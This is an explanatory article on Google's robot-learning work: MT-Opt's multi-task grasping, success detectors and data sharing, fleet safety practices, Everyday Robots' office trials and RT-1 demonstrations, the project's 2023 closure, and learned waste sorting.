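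The 12 test tasks used toy food and a divided plate. One was to lift any object, and seven were to lift a particular one, such as the carrot, the banana or the sausage. The other four were to place an object anywhere on the plate or in a particular section of it. A single network, which took the task's number as an extra input, learned all 12.

Each of the seven arms worked over two bins joined by a motorized hinge. The arm lifted an object from one bin and tried to place it on a plate in the other. The hinge then tipped everything back, so nobody had to reset the scene.

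The arms collected about 800,000 episodes over 16 months, with a break during the COVID-19 pandemic and a move to a different laboratory. *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Hausman and Chebotar, 2021) reports 9,600 robot-hours, or 57 full days of continuous collection on seven robots. At 25 seconds per episode, seven arms could have recorded about 23,000 episodes a day. The average over those 57 days was about 14,000, so the robot-hours included a lot of lost time.

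The easy tasks supplied the first examples for the hard ones. A crude script that picked up objects about 10% of the time was enough to start learning to lift any object. An arm that can lift any object will sometimes lift a carrot, and those episodes gave the network its first successes at that task. But the data became very uneven, with 635,000 episodes for lifting any object and only 4,000 to 6,000 for each of the rarest tasks.

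### Teaching a computer to recognize success

QT-Opt's test for success could show that the gripper had dropped an object, but not whether the object was, for example, a carrot. MT-Opt replaced it with a success detector that used three cameras and gave a separate probability of success for each task. The policy used only one of these cameras. The team added the other two because even people often couldn't judge the result from a single view.

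To start a new task, a user spent about 30 minutes filming successes and near misses, such as an object lying beside the plate. The user filmed successes and failures in pairs, changing the lighting, objects and background between pairs. Otherwise the detector might have associated success with something irrelevant, such as a hand in the picture.

The first version of the success detector made mistakes when the arms produced scenes that nobody had filmed, so people labelled those images too and retrained it. Each task ended up with about 5,000 labelled images. Some labels needed no extra work, because an image of a lifted carrot also counts as a success for lifting any object and a failure for lifting a banana.

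The team tested the detector on images from a robot left out of the training data. On a task's own episodes, the detector wrongly reported success in at most 2% of failures and missed 0 to 10% of successes, depending on the task. It was less reliable on episodes from other tasks, where the detector for the milk carton wrongly reported success 9% of the time. When the detector sorts hundreds of thousands of old recordings, such errors can do harm by putting false successes into the training data.

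Newer detectors need much less preparation because they start from general models that already connect images with language. *TOPReward* (2026) uses such a model without any success labels. On 279 recorded attempts, it had a 96.5% chance of ranking a random success above a random failure.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reported worse results from a wider test of 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5, and the detectors tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. They did well when an object visibly moved, as in most of MT-Opt's tasks, and poorly when the result depended on contact between parts.

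Training on a particular robot still seems to help. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes, all from one model of robot.

### Sharing and rebalancing episodes

When an arm tries to lift the carrot but lifts the banana instead, MT-Opt copies the episode to both tasks, labeling it a failure for the carrot task and a success for the banana task. Kalashnikov and colleagues call this *task impersonation*. They allowed it only within a group of related tasks, so lifting episodes went to other lifting tasks and placing episodes to other placing tasks.

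With copying alone, the common tasks would dominate the training data. MT-Opt therefore rebalances every batch to give each task an equal share of the examples and a fixed ratio of successes to failures. As a result, a rare success may appear in training many times.

To measure what each step contributed, the team trained six versions on the same recordings and had the arms attempt each task 100 times with each version.

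| Episodes used for each task | Rebalanced | Average, 12 tasks | Average, rarest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | No | 32% | 18% |
| Its own | Yes | 55% | 42% |
| Those of related tasks too | No | 46% | 32% |
| Those of related tasks too (MT-Opt) | Yes | 58% | 50% |
| Those of all tasks | No | 21% | 13% |
| Those of all tasks | Yes | 35% | 21% |

Most of the improvement came from rebalancing the data. Once the data were balanced, sharing them among related tasks raised the overall average by only 3 points, which could be chance. Sharing helped the rarest tasks more, raising them from 42% to 50%.

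On the task of lifting any object, MT-Opt succeeded in 89% of attempts, about the same as the 88% for a QT-Opt policy trained on that task alone. Data from other tasks added little because lifting already had 635,000 episodes of its own. On the rare tasks, Hausman and Chebotar report a 50% success rate for MT-Opt, compared with 1% for separately trained QT-Opt policies.

### What the failures taught

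The toy sausage was one of the rare objects. The arms had tried specifically to lift it 5,400 times and succeeded 800 times. The detector found another 11,200 sausage lifts among the attempts to lift any object. About 740,000 of those attempts counted as failures to lift the sausage because the arm had lifted something else or nothing.

Kalashnikov and colleagues trained one policy for this task alone, using all 12,000 successes but only the 4,600 failures from deliberate attempts, and it succeeded 3% of the time. MT-Opt trained on the same data plus the failures from other tasks, and it succeeded 39% of the time. Many of the added failures were good grasps of the wrong object. The network could learn from them that a firm grip on a carrot doesn't count as success when the task is to lift a sausage.

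The shared failures may not explain all of the improvement, however. MT-Opt also learned 12 tasks in one network and rebalanced its data. In the full results, a version that did both but shared no episodes lifted the sausage in 38% of attempts. Learning more tasks together did help with placing objects on the plate. With identical recordings, a network trained on 12 tasks succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 63% for one trained on only two.

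The 96-robot fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses failures differently. The software takes the last few seconds before a failure, finds similar moments in successful attempts, and gives those moments extra weight when the policy learns to imitate. The policy never trains on the failed movements themselves. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, although people still had to label each result and reset the scene.

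### Why sharing everything did harm

Although sharing a few failures between tasks can help, the table shows that giving every episode to every task lowered the average from 55% to 35%, even with rebalancing.

Sharing data among all tasks lowered success on the placing tasks. Success at placing an object in the bottom section of the plate fell from 57% without sharing to 2% with it. Lifting any object reached 95% with full sharing, the best result of any version.

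Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute this to dilution. An arm learning to place a toy on a plate can learn a lot from an attempt in which the toy landed just beside it. An episode of lifting a carrot from the other bin also counts as a failure to place, but it contains nothing about where to let go. The arms had recorded about 758,000 lifting episodes and only 43,000 placing episodes, so after full sharing, nearly all the failures used to train the placing tasks were irrelevant. Rebalancing could not solve this because it controls how many failures the network is trained on, but not which ones.

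Dilution can also happen within a group of related tasks. When the team wanted the arms to lift transparent bottles, every old episode with plastic food correctly counted as a failure, and these episodes could far outnumber the few real attempts at bottles. One remedy is to share every success but only some of the failures. On the original 12 tasks, though, sharing only 15% of the failures lowered the average success rate from 58% to 49%. The right amount of sharing depends on the task, and in MT-Opt people chose the groups by hand.

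### Learning to cover objects with a cloth

The last experiment added two tasks, picking up a cloth and laying it over an object. These were unlike anything in the recordings, so no old episode could count as a success at either. The team trained new success detectors and used the existing lifting and placing policies for the first attempts, which succeeded often enough for learning to begin.

| Practice on the new tasks | Picking up the cloth | Covering an object |
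|---|---|---|
| 11,000 cloth pickups and 3,000 coverings | 70% | 44% |
| The same practice, without the data from the 12 older tasks | 33% | 5% |
| A further 10,000 pickups and 6,000 coverings | 92% | 79% |

The first round took less than a day on seven arms. The older data made a large difference, even though none of them showed a cloth. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because the policy trained without the older data still learned from attempts by the experienced policies.

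Hausman and Chebotar call the 92% and 79% results "zero-shot", a term for tasks a system performs without practice. But according to the full study, the arms had already done about 21,000 cloth pickups and 9,000 coverings. That is far fewer than the 580,000 grasps used for QT-Opt, but each new task still needed its own detector and thousands of attempts before the arms could do it reliably.

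## How the arm teams kept robots running safely

Collecting QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps and MT-Opt's 800,000 episodes required arms that could work for months without damaging themselves or constantly needing help. Ibarz and colleagues recorded what the teams had learned about this in a review, and four of its six authors had worked on QT-Opt. They acknowledge that it contains "numerous opinions". The review reports only one measured effect on performance from running a fleet, that of worn gripper fingers. The rest of what it says about fleets is mostly the teams' observations and advice they did not test.

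### Keeping an arm above its bin

The most direct way to prevent a dangerous movement is to make sure the policy can't choose it. The cross-entropy method made this easy on the grasping arms, because the program compares dozens of candidate movements and can throw some away before it picks one. Put together, the safeguards in the review work like this:

1. Engineers give the software a geometric model of the arm and its surroundings, including the edges of the space in which the gripper may move. For the 2016 arms, Levine and colleagues set these edges by moving the arm into each corner of the workspace and storing the coordinates.
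2. The program samples candidate movements and works out where each would leave the gripper.
3. It rejects any candidate that ends outside the space above the bin or bends a joint past its limit, and samples again until it has enough acceptable ones. The 2016 software also rejected turns of more than 180 degrees.
4. The neural network scores the candidates that remain, and the arm carries out the best one at a limited speed.
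5. If the gripper hits something, a force sensor at the wrist registers the impact and the arm stops.

The 2016 software checked where a movement ended but not the path it took. That is enough if the permitted space is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points inside it stays inside. The box-shaped space above a bin is convex, but a pillar in a room would block some of those lines. Ibarz and colleagues list convex workspaces among the features that let several grasping projects run without supervision.

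The limits also rule out some useful movements, which is why QT-Opt's arms could not reach some small objects in the corners of the bin.

Rejecting a command is harder when a policy network outputs only one, because there are no others to fall back on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) describes correcting the command instead. Each joint had a maximum speed and a fixed range, and the gripper had to stay inside an imaginary sphere. If a command would have taken the gripper outside, the software redirected the movement along the sphere's surface and added a push back towards the centre. These limits were enough when the robot touched nothing, but the researchers had to add more safety rules for tasks that involved contact.

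A team could instead subtract reward for dangerous movements and let the policy learn to avoid them. Ibarz and colleagues found this difficult because the size of the penalty needs careful tuning. The robot also has to make some dangerous movements before it can learn from the penalty, whereas a rejection rule works from the first attempt.

### Objects the software has no model of

The geometric model covers the arm, the bin and the table, but not the objects in the bin. Nobody had measured the roughly 1,000 objects that QT-Opt's arms handled, and their positions changed with every attempt. If a stapler stood on end in the middle of the permitted space, the software would let the gripper come down on it. The engineers could not forbid contact, since the arm has to touch objects to grasp them and sometimes needs to push one aside first.

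The force sensor handles these cases. If the policy's command is to lower the gripper by 10 centimetres and the gripper hits the stapler after 6, the arm stops there. The next camera image shows the gripper higher than commanded, but the recording is still usable for training because the learning algorithm treats it as a movement that achieved less than expected.

But the sensor reacts only after the gripper has hit something, and because it measures forces on the gripper, it would not detect a blow to the arm's elbow. Some projects relied partly or wholly on hardware that gives way under pressure. The 2016 grippers, for example, had flexible fingers that adapted to odd shapes but held objects loosely.

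Ibarz and colleagues judge that rejection and force stops together provide "a workable level of safety" for this kind of task. They base this judgement on experience with the arms, and their review has no figures to check it against, such as how often the sensor stopped an arm, how many collisions got past the checks, or what force triggered a stop. Google's later waste-sorting robots used a limit of 7 newtons.

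The judgement also applies only to nearly static tasks, in which little moves unless the arm moves it. When an arm above a bin stops, the cup under it usually stays still and the danger is over. In an open room, a person can walk into a space that was empty when the software checked it. People also move furniture, so a model of the room that was accurate in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

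Stopping is dangerous for some robots. A four-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, so the review describes other methods for walking robots, such as limiting how far the body could tilt during training. In another project, the robot learned to predict when it was about to fall, and a separate policy for standing up then took over. The review reports that this greatly reduced falls during training.

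Safety checks are still necessary after training. The team tested the walking policies extensively in simulation before putting them on a real robot, but occasionally one still misbehaved. Simple limits on power, torque and acceleration then shut the robot down.

### Avoiding damage and repeating the task

Ibarz and colleagues use the word *persistence* for a robot's ability to keep collecting data with very little human help. They divide it into self-persistence and task persistence. Self-persistence means that the robot keeps its full range of motion, so it must not damage itself. Task persistence means that the robot can attempt the task repeatedly, which depends as much on the objects and the workspace as on the robot.

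The limits on movement help with self-persistence, but exploration can wear out an arm even if it never hits anything. If the software picks each random variation independently, it may push the gripper left at one moment and right at the next, which makes the movement jerky. To prevent this, the software can make each random push resemble the one before it, or filter out rapid changes before the command reaches the motors. According to the review, these methods work well but may need manual tuning. It gives no figures for the damage avoided.

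Task persistence was easy to achieve for grasping. The arm dropped the object back into the bin, usually in a new position, so the next attempt differed slightly from the last. Pictures taken before and after the drop were also used to label the attempt. The bin's sloping sides usually kept objects from falling out or getting wedged in a corner.

For most other tasks, the robot has to do more before it can try again.

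| Task | What has to happen before the next attempt |
|---|---|
| Grasping from a bin | Open the gripper above the bin |
| Placing an object on a plate | Return the object to the first bin |
| Screwing a cap onto a bottle | Unscrew the cap |
| Pouring | Return the contents to the first container |
| Cutting food or paper | Bring a new piece |

In MT-Opt, the motorized hinge returned the objects after each placing attempt, while magnets held the plate in position. The mechanism took engineering work, and Kalashnikov and colleagues thank two people for improving it. But a hinge can't unscrew a cap, so the robot would first have to learn to do that, which may be as hard as screwing the cap on. Resetting a pouring or assembly task can take several such steps. Cutting can't be reversed, so another robot might have to fetch new material, which could be harder than the cutting.

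Even a simple task can become impossible to repeat if the robot knocks an object out of reach. The software may not detect this, because it is hard to tell from an image that something has fallen out of the bin. Ibarz and colleagues considered task persistence, the problem of keeping a task repeatable, mostly unsolved.

### When people have to do the resetting

Two experiments in the review relied on people to reset the task. In one, Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues taught a robot to hit a hockey puck into a goal 1.4 metres away (*Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). The method updated the policy after every 10 attempts and needed 20 to 25 updates, or 200 to 250 attempts. Each attempt lasted about five seconds, so the robot learned the shot from roughly 20 minutes of movement.

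The method used data extremely efficiently, but it needed consistent starting positions, so somebody had to bring the puck back to the stick each time. In the other experiment, a four-legged robot learned to walk in a space 5 metres long, and a person returned it to the start whenever it reached the end.

According to Ibarz and colleagues, both experiments stopped because the people doing the resets developed back pain. By then the teams had only a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 attempts. Ibarz and colleagues do not report how many people were affected or how serious the pain was, but the experience shows why hand resets could not have supported the grasping fleets. If a person took ten seconds to reset each of QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps, the job would take about 40 working weeks.

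A robot with two arms can sometimes reset its own task. In an experiment with a shape-sorting toy, one arm learned to insert a block into a cube while the other held the cube and moved it to a new position between attempts. A more general solution is to train a second policy that undoes the task. The review describes a 2018 method of this kind, but it had been tested only on tasks with a single starting point that the robot could reach from most situations.

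*Don't Start From Scratch* (2022) took this further on real robots, which alternated between doing a task and reversing it. In one task, each try lasted 20 steps and a person reset the scene every 400 steps, or once every 20 tries. About half of those tries were attempts to restore the scene. The researchers had hoped to need no manual resets, but the robot sometimes got into situations it could not recover from.

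### One operator for seven arms

One operator could look after all seven QT-Opt arms because the movement limits and automatic resets replaced most of what a person beside each robot used to do. The operator mainly changed the objects and dealt with faults.

The ratio of one to seven applies only to working hours. A 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, and the arms ran unattended for the rest. The ratio also leaves out other labour. *QT-Opt* acknowledges two people who oversaw the robots, and *MT-Opt* thanks five for operating them.

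Arms that ran "round the clock" still had downtime. Seven arms running continuously for four months would accumulate about 20,000 robot-hours. Even if every grasp had taken 25 seconds, as an MT-Opt episode did, QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps would account for about 4,000 of those hours. The team collected the data in several experiments, and hardware faults also interrupted the work. To lengthen the time between failures, Ibarz and colleagues advise teams to find the cause of every human intervention and add a backup, so that the same fault does not stop the robot again.

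A robot can keep running and still record useless data, as happened on nights when the ceiling lights switched off and the cameras recorded very dark images. Some labels may also have been wrong, because the drop test could label a successful grasp as a failure if both of its pictures were nearly black. The review does not report how many attempts the team lost.

Some variation in lighting is useful because a policy trained only on daytime images may fail in the evening. Collecting data at all hours should make the policy more reliable, but the night images were too dark to show what the arm was doing.

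The authors recommend looking at a sample of the recordings regularly, which would reveal a dark image at once. They also recommend training on the data early and retraining often, because a fault that nobody notices in the files may show up as a policy that fails to improve. The 2016 team updated its network only four times in two months, so a problem could have gone undetected for nearly two weeks. Both precautions are sensible and take little effort, but the review does not measure how many faults either one caught.

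### Worn fingers and fair comparisons

The review gives a measured effect for only one operating problem, finger wear. When the team retested the best policy from the 2016 project, its success rate fell by 5% after as few as 800 grasps on a single robot. That is about three hours of work at the 2016 fleet's average of 14 seconds per attempt. Ibarz and colleagues call the drop consistent, but they do not report how many tests or robots they based this on, so the exact rate of wear is uncertain.

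A loss of this size can distort research results, because some of the improvements the teams measured were similar or smaller. QT-Opt gained 6 points when the policy determined when to stop, and MT-Opt gained 3 points from sharing balanced data among related tasks.

Suppose two policies would both succeed in 80% of grasps with new fingers. If an arm tests the first policy in the morning and the second in the afternoon, the second may reach only 75% because the fingers have worn down. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that the first policy was better. Changes in daylight could mislead them too.

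To address this, the review recommends A/B testing. The arm could switch between the two policies throughout the day, so that both work with equally worn fingers and in similar light. Any remaining difference is then more likely to come from the policies. The review does not report a trial of this method on the arms.

Side-by-side tests make a comparison fairer, but they do not restore the lost performance. To restore it, the authors suggest policies that keep learning from recent attempts, so that they adjust to the robot's current condition. They saw the need for this most clearly in walking robots, where wear and other hardware changes could make a trained policy stop working within a few weeks.

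## Everyday Robots: more than 100 robots in Google's offices

In late 2015, X took in several robotics start-ups that Google had bought. Hans Peter Brøndmo, who led this work as X's Chief Robot Officer, writes in *Inside Robotics at X* (2017) that the aim was to find products with clear customers, but that robotics still had basic engineering problems to solve. His team worked with Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, to study how to teach robots from experience that many of them shared, from human demonstrations, and from simulation.

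By 2019 the team had moved from the laboratory into its own offices. An office is much less predictable than a bin, because people stop suddenly to chat and chairs turn up in new places. In *Introducing the Everyday Robot Project*, Brøndmo (2019) concluded that engineers could not program a robot for all this and would have to teach it instead. The robots' first job was sorting waste. The team didn't know whether they could do it, but expected to find out in less than a year. Each night, tens of thousands of virtual robots practised in a simulated office. Real robots then refined the skill, and their experience went back into the training data for all of them.

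### One arm on a wheeled base

*Music Mode* (Cuan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes the robot's hardware. It had a single arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, on a base that could drive and turn but not slide sideways. The head could turn and tilt, and had a microphone for spoken commands and cameras that helped the robot recognize objects. A spinning laser scanner at the front measured distances.

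Wheels limit a robot to flat floors, but they have a safety advantage over legs. Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, points out in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* (2026) that a humanoid falls if it loses power. Even staying upright can require fast, forceful leg movements. For work near people, Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base, roughly the design X had chosen.

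### Office jobs and data jobs

In November 2021, Brøndmo (2021) announced in *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab* that more than 100 prototypes were working around Google's offices. The project left X to become a separate Alphabet company called Everyday Robots, and planned to expand its trials to more of Google's Bay Area campuses.

Some of the robots' jobs were trials of a service that an office might want, while others existed to produce training data.

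| Job | Place | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping tables after lunch | Cafés | Service |
| Opening doors to check whether meeting rooms needed tidying | Offices | Service |
| Straightening chairs | Cafés | Service, and a test of reusing the door-opening skill |
| Sorting waste | Offices | Service and training data |
| Recording demonstrations | Mock kitchens | Training data |

The same robot could switch between jobs. It wiped tables with a squeegee and opened doors with the same gripper it used for cups.

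Brøndmo's main evidence of progress was that one robot could learn to open doors with 90% success in less than a day of real-world practice. In 2016, he writes, learning a simple grasp with 75% success had taken the equivalent of four months on one robot. This is consistent with the 3,000 robot-hours that Levine reported for the grasping arms, which equal 125 days of continuous work.

But the comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was. The figure for doors leaves out practice in simulation, which the 2016 arms did not have. The arms also had to grasp varied, unfamiliar objects, while office door handles tend to look alike. Brøndmo does not report how many doors or attempts the 90% covers.

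### Working among staff

Between 2021 and 2023 the robots worked in several buildings in Mountain View, near hundreds of people a week, including software engineers and chefs. According to Cuan and colleagues, a human operator stayed on site to monitor them because they were prototypes. Engineers also sent new software to the robots every day, which is another good reason for on-site supervision. The study does not give the number of robots per operator, so it is hard to tell from the size of the fleet how much labour it saved.

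The published accounts contain little about what happened when a person blocked a robot. X's *Everyday Robots*, a retrospective page about the project, states that sensor data allowed the robots to work safely among people, but gives no measurements. Brøndmo said in 2021 that the team was still making sure the robots didn't get stuck in the corridor. Neither he nor Cuan and colleagues explain whether a blocked robot waited, backed away or took another route, or how close it came to people.

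Cuan and colleagues don't report how often the robots broke down. They mention regular hardware tests, and the lead engineer on their project was a hardware test engineer, but they don't describe the tests.

Employees' reactions are better documented, because Cuan, the project's artist-in-residence, studied the noise the robots made. The motors and the laser scanner whirred as the robot worked. Her team wrote software that played a different instrument for each moving part, such as piano for the elbow and a triangle for the gripper.

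In an experiment, 18 employees watched a robot dance, drive across a room and wipe a table, once with its ordinary noise, once with orchestral music and once with amplified machine sounds. On a five-point scale that covered traits such as likeability, intelligence and safety, the robot averaged 3.86 with the music and 2.97 without it. People also said they would feel more comfortable near the robot with the music. The music made the robot seem safer but didn't change what it did, which is a reason not to treat employees' comfort as evidence about the risk of an accident.

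The team then put the music on every robot, more than 180 in all, and operators switched it on once a week. In the first month, operators wrote down 13 comments from people passing by, of which six were positive, five neutral and two negative. One person thought the music could help people avoid bumping into the robot, and another found it too loud. Operators also collected seven comments when no music was playing, of which five were neutral, one positive and one negative. All 20 comments were volunteered and written down by the robots' own operators, and they are too few to show what most of the staff thought.

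### Recording demonstrations for RT-1

While some robots cleaned tables, human operators used others to record demonstrations. They recorded about 130,000 with 13 robots over 17 months, or roughly 28 per robot per working day. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) used these demonstrations to train a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. This model was the predecessor of RT-2, which AutoRT later used.

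They worked in what Google called *robot classrooms*, rooms with sections of kitchen counter modelled on a real office kitchen. Recording went like this:

1. The robot drives itself to a station.
2. Software picks an instruction, such as "place water bottle upright", and a new arrangement of the scene. It balances its choices so that no task dominates the data.
3. The robot tells the operator how to rearrange the objects and what to demonstrate.
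4. The operator stands in view of the robot and steers it with two virtual-reality controllers. The gripper copies the movement of the operator's hand, and a joystick drives the base.
5. The computer stores the images and movements together with the instruction.

The operators watched the objects directly, as did those in the Chinese experiment that Peng described, where the recordings did not show why the robot moved as it did. Even if RT-1's data had the same fault, the model still learned from it. RT-1 succeeded in 97% of tests on instructions it had trained on, and in 76% of tests on new combinations of familiar actions and objects.

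The dataset covers 744 instructions but far fewer kinds of movement, because "pick up the apple" and "pick up the sponge" count as two instructions. Four basic skills account for 713 of the 744: lifting an object, moving it next to another, putting it into a container and taking it out.

To find out whether the model needed more recordings or more variety, Brohan and colleagues retrained it on parts of the data.

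| Training data | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Extra objects in view | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 76% | 83% | 59% |
| About half the recordings, all tasks | 71% | 52% | 39% | 59% |
| 97% of the recordings, three-quarters of the tasks | 86% | 67% | 42% | 53% |

Removing a quarter of the tasks eliminated only 3% of the recordings, yet it hurt performance in new situations almost as much as removing half the recordings. Brohan and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity. Each test in new situations had only about 20 to 30 trials, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall pattern is strong. This is a disadvantage for a fleet that repeats one task day and night, since it produces many recordings with little variety.

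### Why the team used demonstrations

Brohan and colleagues describe autonomous collection as "engineering-heavy" and demonstrations as "expensive", but they do not argue that demonstrations are better.

MT-Opt took 16 months to cover 12 tasks, which may explain why a team that wanted many tasks would accept the expense of human demonstrations. A demonstration needs neither a success detector nor lucky early successes, because a person performs the task and the software already has the instruction. Adding a task therefore takes only a new instruction and some of an operator's time.

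Imitation has limits. Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that copies people may never outperform them, and that RT-1 could not produce a completely new motion. Learning by imitation also makes no use of failed attempts, so when the team added old QT-Opt recordings to RT-1's training data, it included only the 209,000 successful grasps. Adding them raised the robot's success at picking objects from a bin from 22% to 39% over 72 attempts, although a different type of arm had made the recordings. When trained on the QT-Opt recordings alone, the robot never succeeded.

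The team kept using self-practice but moved some of it into simulation. A policy trained on real data made the first attempts in simulation, and reinforcement learning improved it until it had produced 518,000 successful episodes with new objects. Adding these episodes to the training data raised RT-1's success rate with the real versions of those objects from 23% to 87%.

RT-1 was still a research system. In a test with 15 long requests, a language model divided each request into steps for RT-1. The robot completed about two-thirds of the requests in the kitchen that the classrooms were modeled on, and about the same share in a kitchen where it had not trained. According to the documentation, RT-1 is "not suitable for interaction with humans", and nobody had evaluated it for use outside research.

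### The 2023 closure

On January 20, 2023, Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 6% of its workforce. Everyday Robots, which employed more than 200 people, was one of the few projects it closed in the cuts, according to *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023), which relays reporting by Wired. The robots had done some cleaning in Alphabet's offices but never became a product. A former employee told Wired that the company could not decide whether it was an advanced research project or a business.

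That indecision is visible in the work. A cleaning business would want robots to repeat a few jobs cheaply and reliably, while the RT-1 results were a reason to record as many different tasks as possible. But this explanation comes from one unnamed person, and the only official reason was the budget.

A spokesperson said in February that part of the team and some of the technology would move to Google Research. X's retrospective instead names DeepMind, Google's other large AI laboratory, and dates the move to January. The two accounts may describe the same transfer, because Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind that April. Alphabet did not say how many staff would stay.

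Morris (2023) reported in Fortune that the cuts had led to more than 100 robots being switched off. Some must have been switched back on later, since X says the hardware continues to support Google's robotics research.

### How much patience robots need

Brøndmo later argued that robots able to work flexibly in the real world will take much longer to build than Silicon Valley expects. In an essay summarized in Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024), he wrote that systems this complex need more patience than venture-backed start-ups have historically had. He feared that the United States would lose its lead through impatience.

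Brøndmo's argument rests partly on how much data robots need. Google's roboticists had disagreed about how much of its behaviour a robot should learn. Some expected the best early results from combining learning with hand-written instructions. Others, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, wanted end-to-end learning, in which a robot gets a general task and works out for itself how to do it. Brøndmo came to believe end-to-end learning would take "many, many thousands, maybe even millions of robots" working in the real world, unless the tasks were narrow and well defined.

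Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. In September 2025 he published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them in about three months. It learned from people who steered it through each task hundreds of times.

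This result is evidence against pessimism about how much robots can learn from modest amounts of data, but each challenge was the kind of narrow task for which Brøndmo had made an exception. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, light or sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. The weakest part of Brøndmo's estimate seems to be its assumption that robots must collect the data. Generalist AI's half a million hours of recordings came mostly from people.

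The two agree more about patience than their forecasts suggest. Holson notes that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had cars on the road in 2009, but that he could not buy a ride until 2024. Investors had already put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026 when Lichtenberg's article appeared that year, but it is unclear whether they will wait 15 years for results. Alphabet waited that long for Waymo but gave Everyday Robots about seven years.

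## Sorting waste in three office buildings

Before Alphabet closed Everyday Robots, part of its fleet had spent two years learning to sort office waste. In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) describe training the robots with a version of QT-Opt, first in robot classrooms and then at the waste stations that office staff used every day.

### One object at a time

Each station had three trays, for recycling, compost and landfill. People outside the project threw their waste away as usual and sometimes chose the wrong tray. X told WIRED in 2019 that its employees misplaced about 20% of their waste.

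In each episode, the robot tries to sort one object, such as a compostable paper cup lying in the landfill tray. The robot drives to the station, holds its arm above the trays, and hands control to the learned policy. About once a second, the policy moves the arm or the base, or ends the episode, which opens the gripper. The reward is 1 if a misplaced object lands in the correct tray and 0 otherwise.

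A robot that picks up a correctly placed can and puts it back therefore gets no reward. But once the can is in the gripper, the camera image may no longer show which tray it came from, so the team gave the network a memory of the last six steps.

The robot also has to recognise that a paper cup belongs in the compost, which it can hardly learn from grasping. A separate image network, trained on 30,000 labelled pictures from the robots' cameras, marks each misplaced object with a dot whose colour indicates the correct tray. The policy receives these dots along with the camera image, so it mainly has to learn how to pick things up. It may also be able to sort objects that no robot has handled before.

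### From a crude script to the offices

The training went through five stages, and the last three repeated for months.

1. A scripted policy picks a detected object at random, reaches for it, closes the gripper and lifts. About 20% of these grasps succeed. The script makes no attempt to sort.
2. Virtual robots start from the same script and then improve through reinforcement learning. Another network makes the simulated pictures look more like real ones, so that the resulting policy also works, though poorly, on a real robot.
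3. In the classrooms, 20 robots practise at 20 waste stations, using the script and the simulation-trained policy at first and better policies later. Staff put objects in the trays and shuffle them several times a day.
4. After about a week, the team retrains the policy on everything collected so far. If the new version performs better, it controls the next round of practice.
5. A fleet of 23 robots takes the best version to 30 waste stations in three office buildings, and their recordings join the training data.

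QT-Opt's simulations had shown that a script alone produces poor training data because its movements vary so little. Herzog and colleagues therefore combined the script with the cross-entropy method. The script supplies only a target point, such as a spot just above the cup, and the cross-entropy method searches for movements that would end near it. This search makes the same kind of small errors that the learned policy will make later, so the recordings cover the kinds of movement the policy will need to judge.

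When the simulated crisp packets were rigid, the policy learned to end the episode as soon as it saw one, and it did the same with real packets. A flat, rigid packet is almost impossible to grip, but a real one crumples when the fingers press down on it. The robots tried to pick up packets only after the team made the simulated ones deformable.

### Why the robots learned 15 tasks to do one

A robot that can barely grasp will almost never sort anything by accident. As an invented example, suppose it lifts something in 20% of attempts, a quarter of the objects are misplaced, one lift in ten ends above a different tray, and half of those end above the correct one. Multiplying these rates gives one successful sort in 400 attempts, too few for the algorithm to learn much from.

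The team therefore trained one policy on 15 tasks together, as in MT-Opt. The easiest task was lifting any object. Others included lifting an object of a particular type or from a particular tray, lifting a misplaced object, and moving any object to another tray. The hardest was the full sorting task. In the example, a robot that has learned to lift misplaced objects 80% of the time would complete a sort about once in 25 attempts, even if it still chose the tray at random. When the policy for all 15 tasks had stopped improving, the team switched to collecting data and training on the full sorting task only.

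### Office scenes in the classroom

A robot can practise on a particular mess in an office tray during only one visit, because the tray holds something else by the next. The team therefore rebuilt the most common office scenes in the classrooms, where 20 robots could practise on them repeatedly, and updated them as the waste in the offices changed.

For the tests, the team took nine difficult scenes from the offices and recorded how many objects of each type lay in each tray. In one scene, the recycling tray held two bottles and six cans, and the other two trays held assorted cups, napkins and paper containers. Staff could then recreate each scene for every version of the policy, placing the objects randomly within their trays. Three more scenes included objects the robots had never handled, such as a face mask and a banana peel.

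The team rebuilt common scenes for its main tests and left out much of the unusual waste. Food scraps, books and reusable plates also turned up in the offices, but too rarely to include.

### Three limits on the robot's movements

Herzog and colleagues used three protections while the robots worked at a station.

The first limits where a movement may end, as on the grasping arms. The gripper must stay inside a box that covers the trays and the space just above them, and it may not point upwards. The base must stay inside a rectangle in front of the station. If the search samples a target outside these areas, the software moves the target back to the edge before the network scores it. This prevents the robot from reaching behind the station or driving down the corridor during an attempt. But a person throwing away a cup stands in the same rectangle and reaches into the same box. The box doesn't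 apply to the elbow, which can stick out to the side. The base also drives in curves, so it could in principle leave the rectangle briefly on the way to a permitted target.

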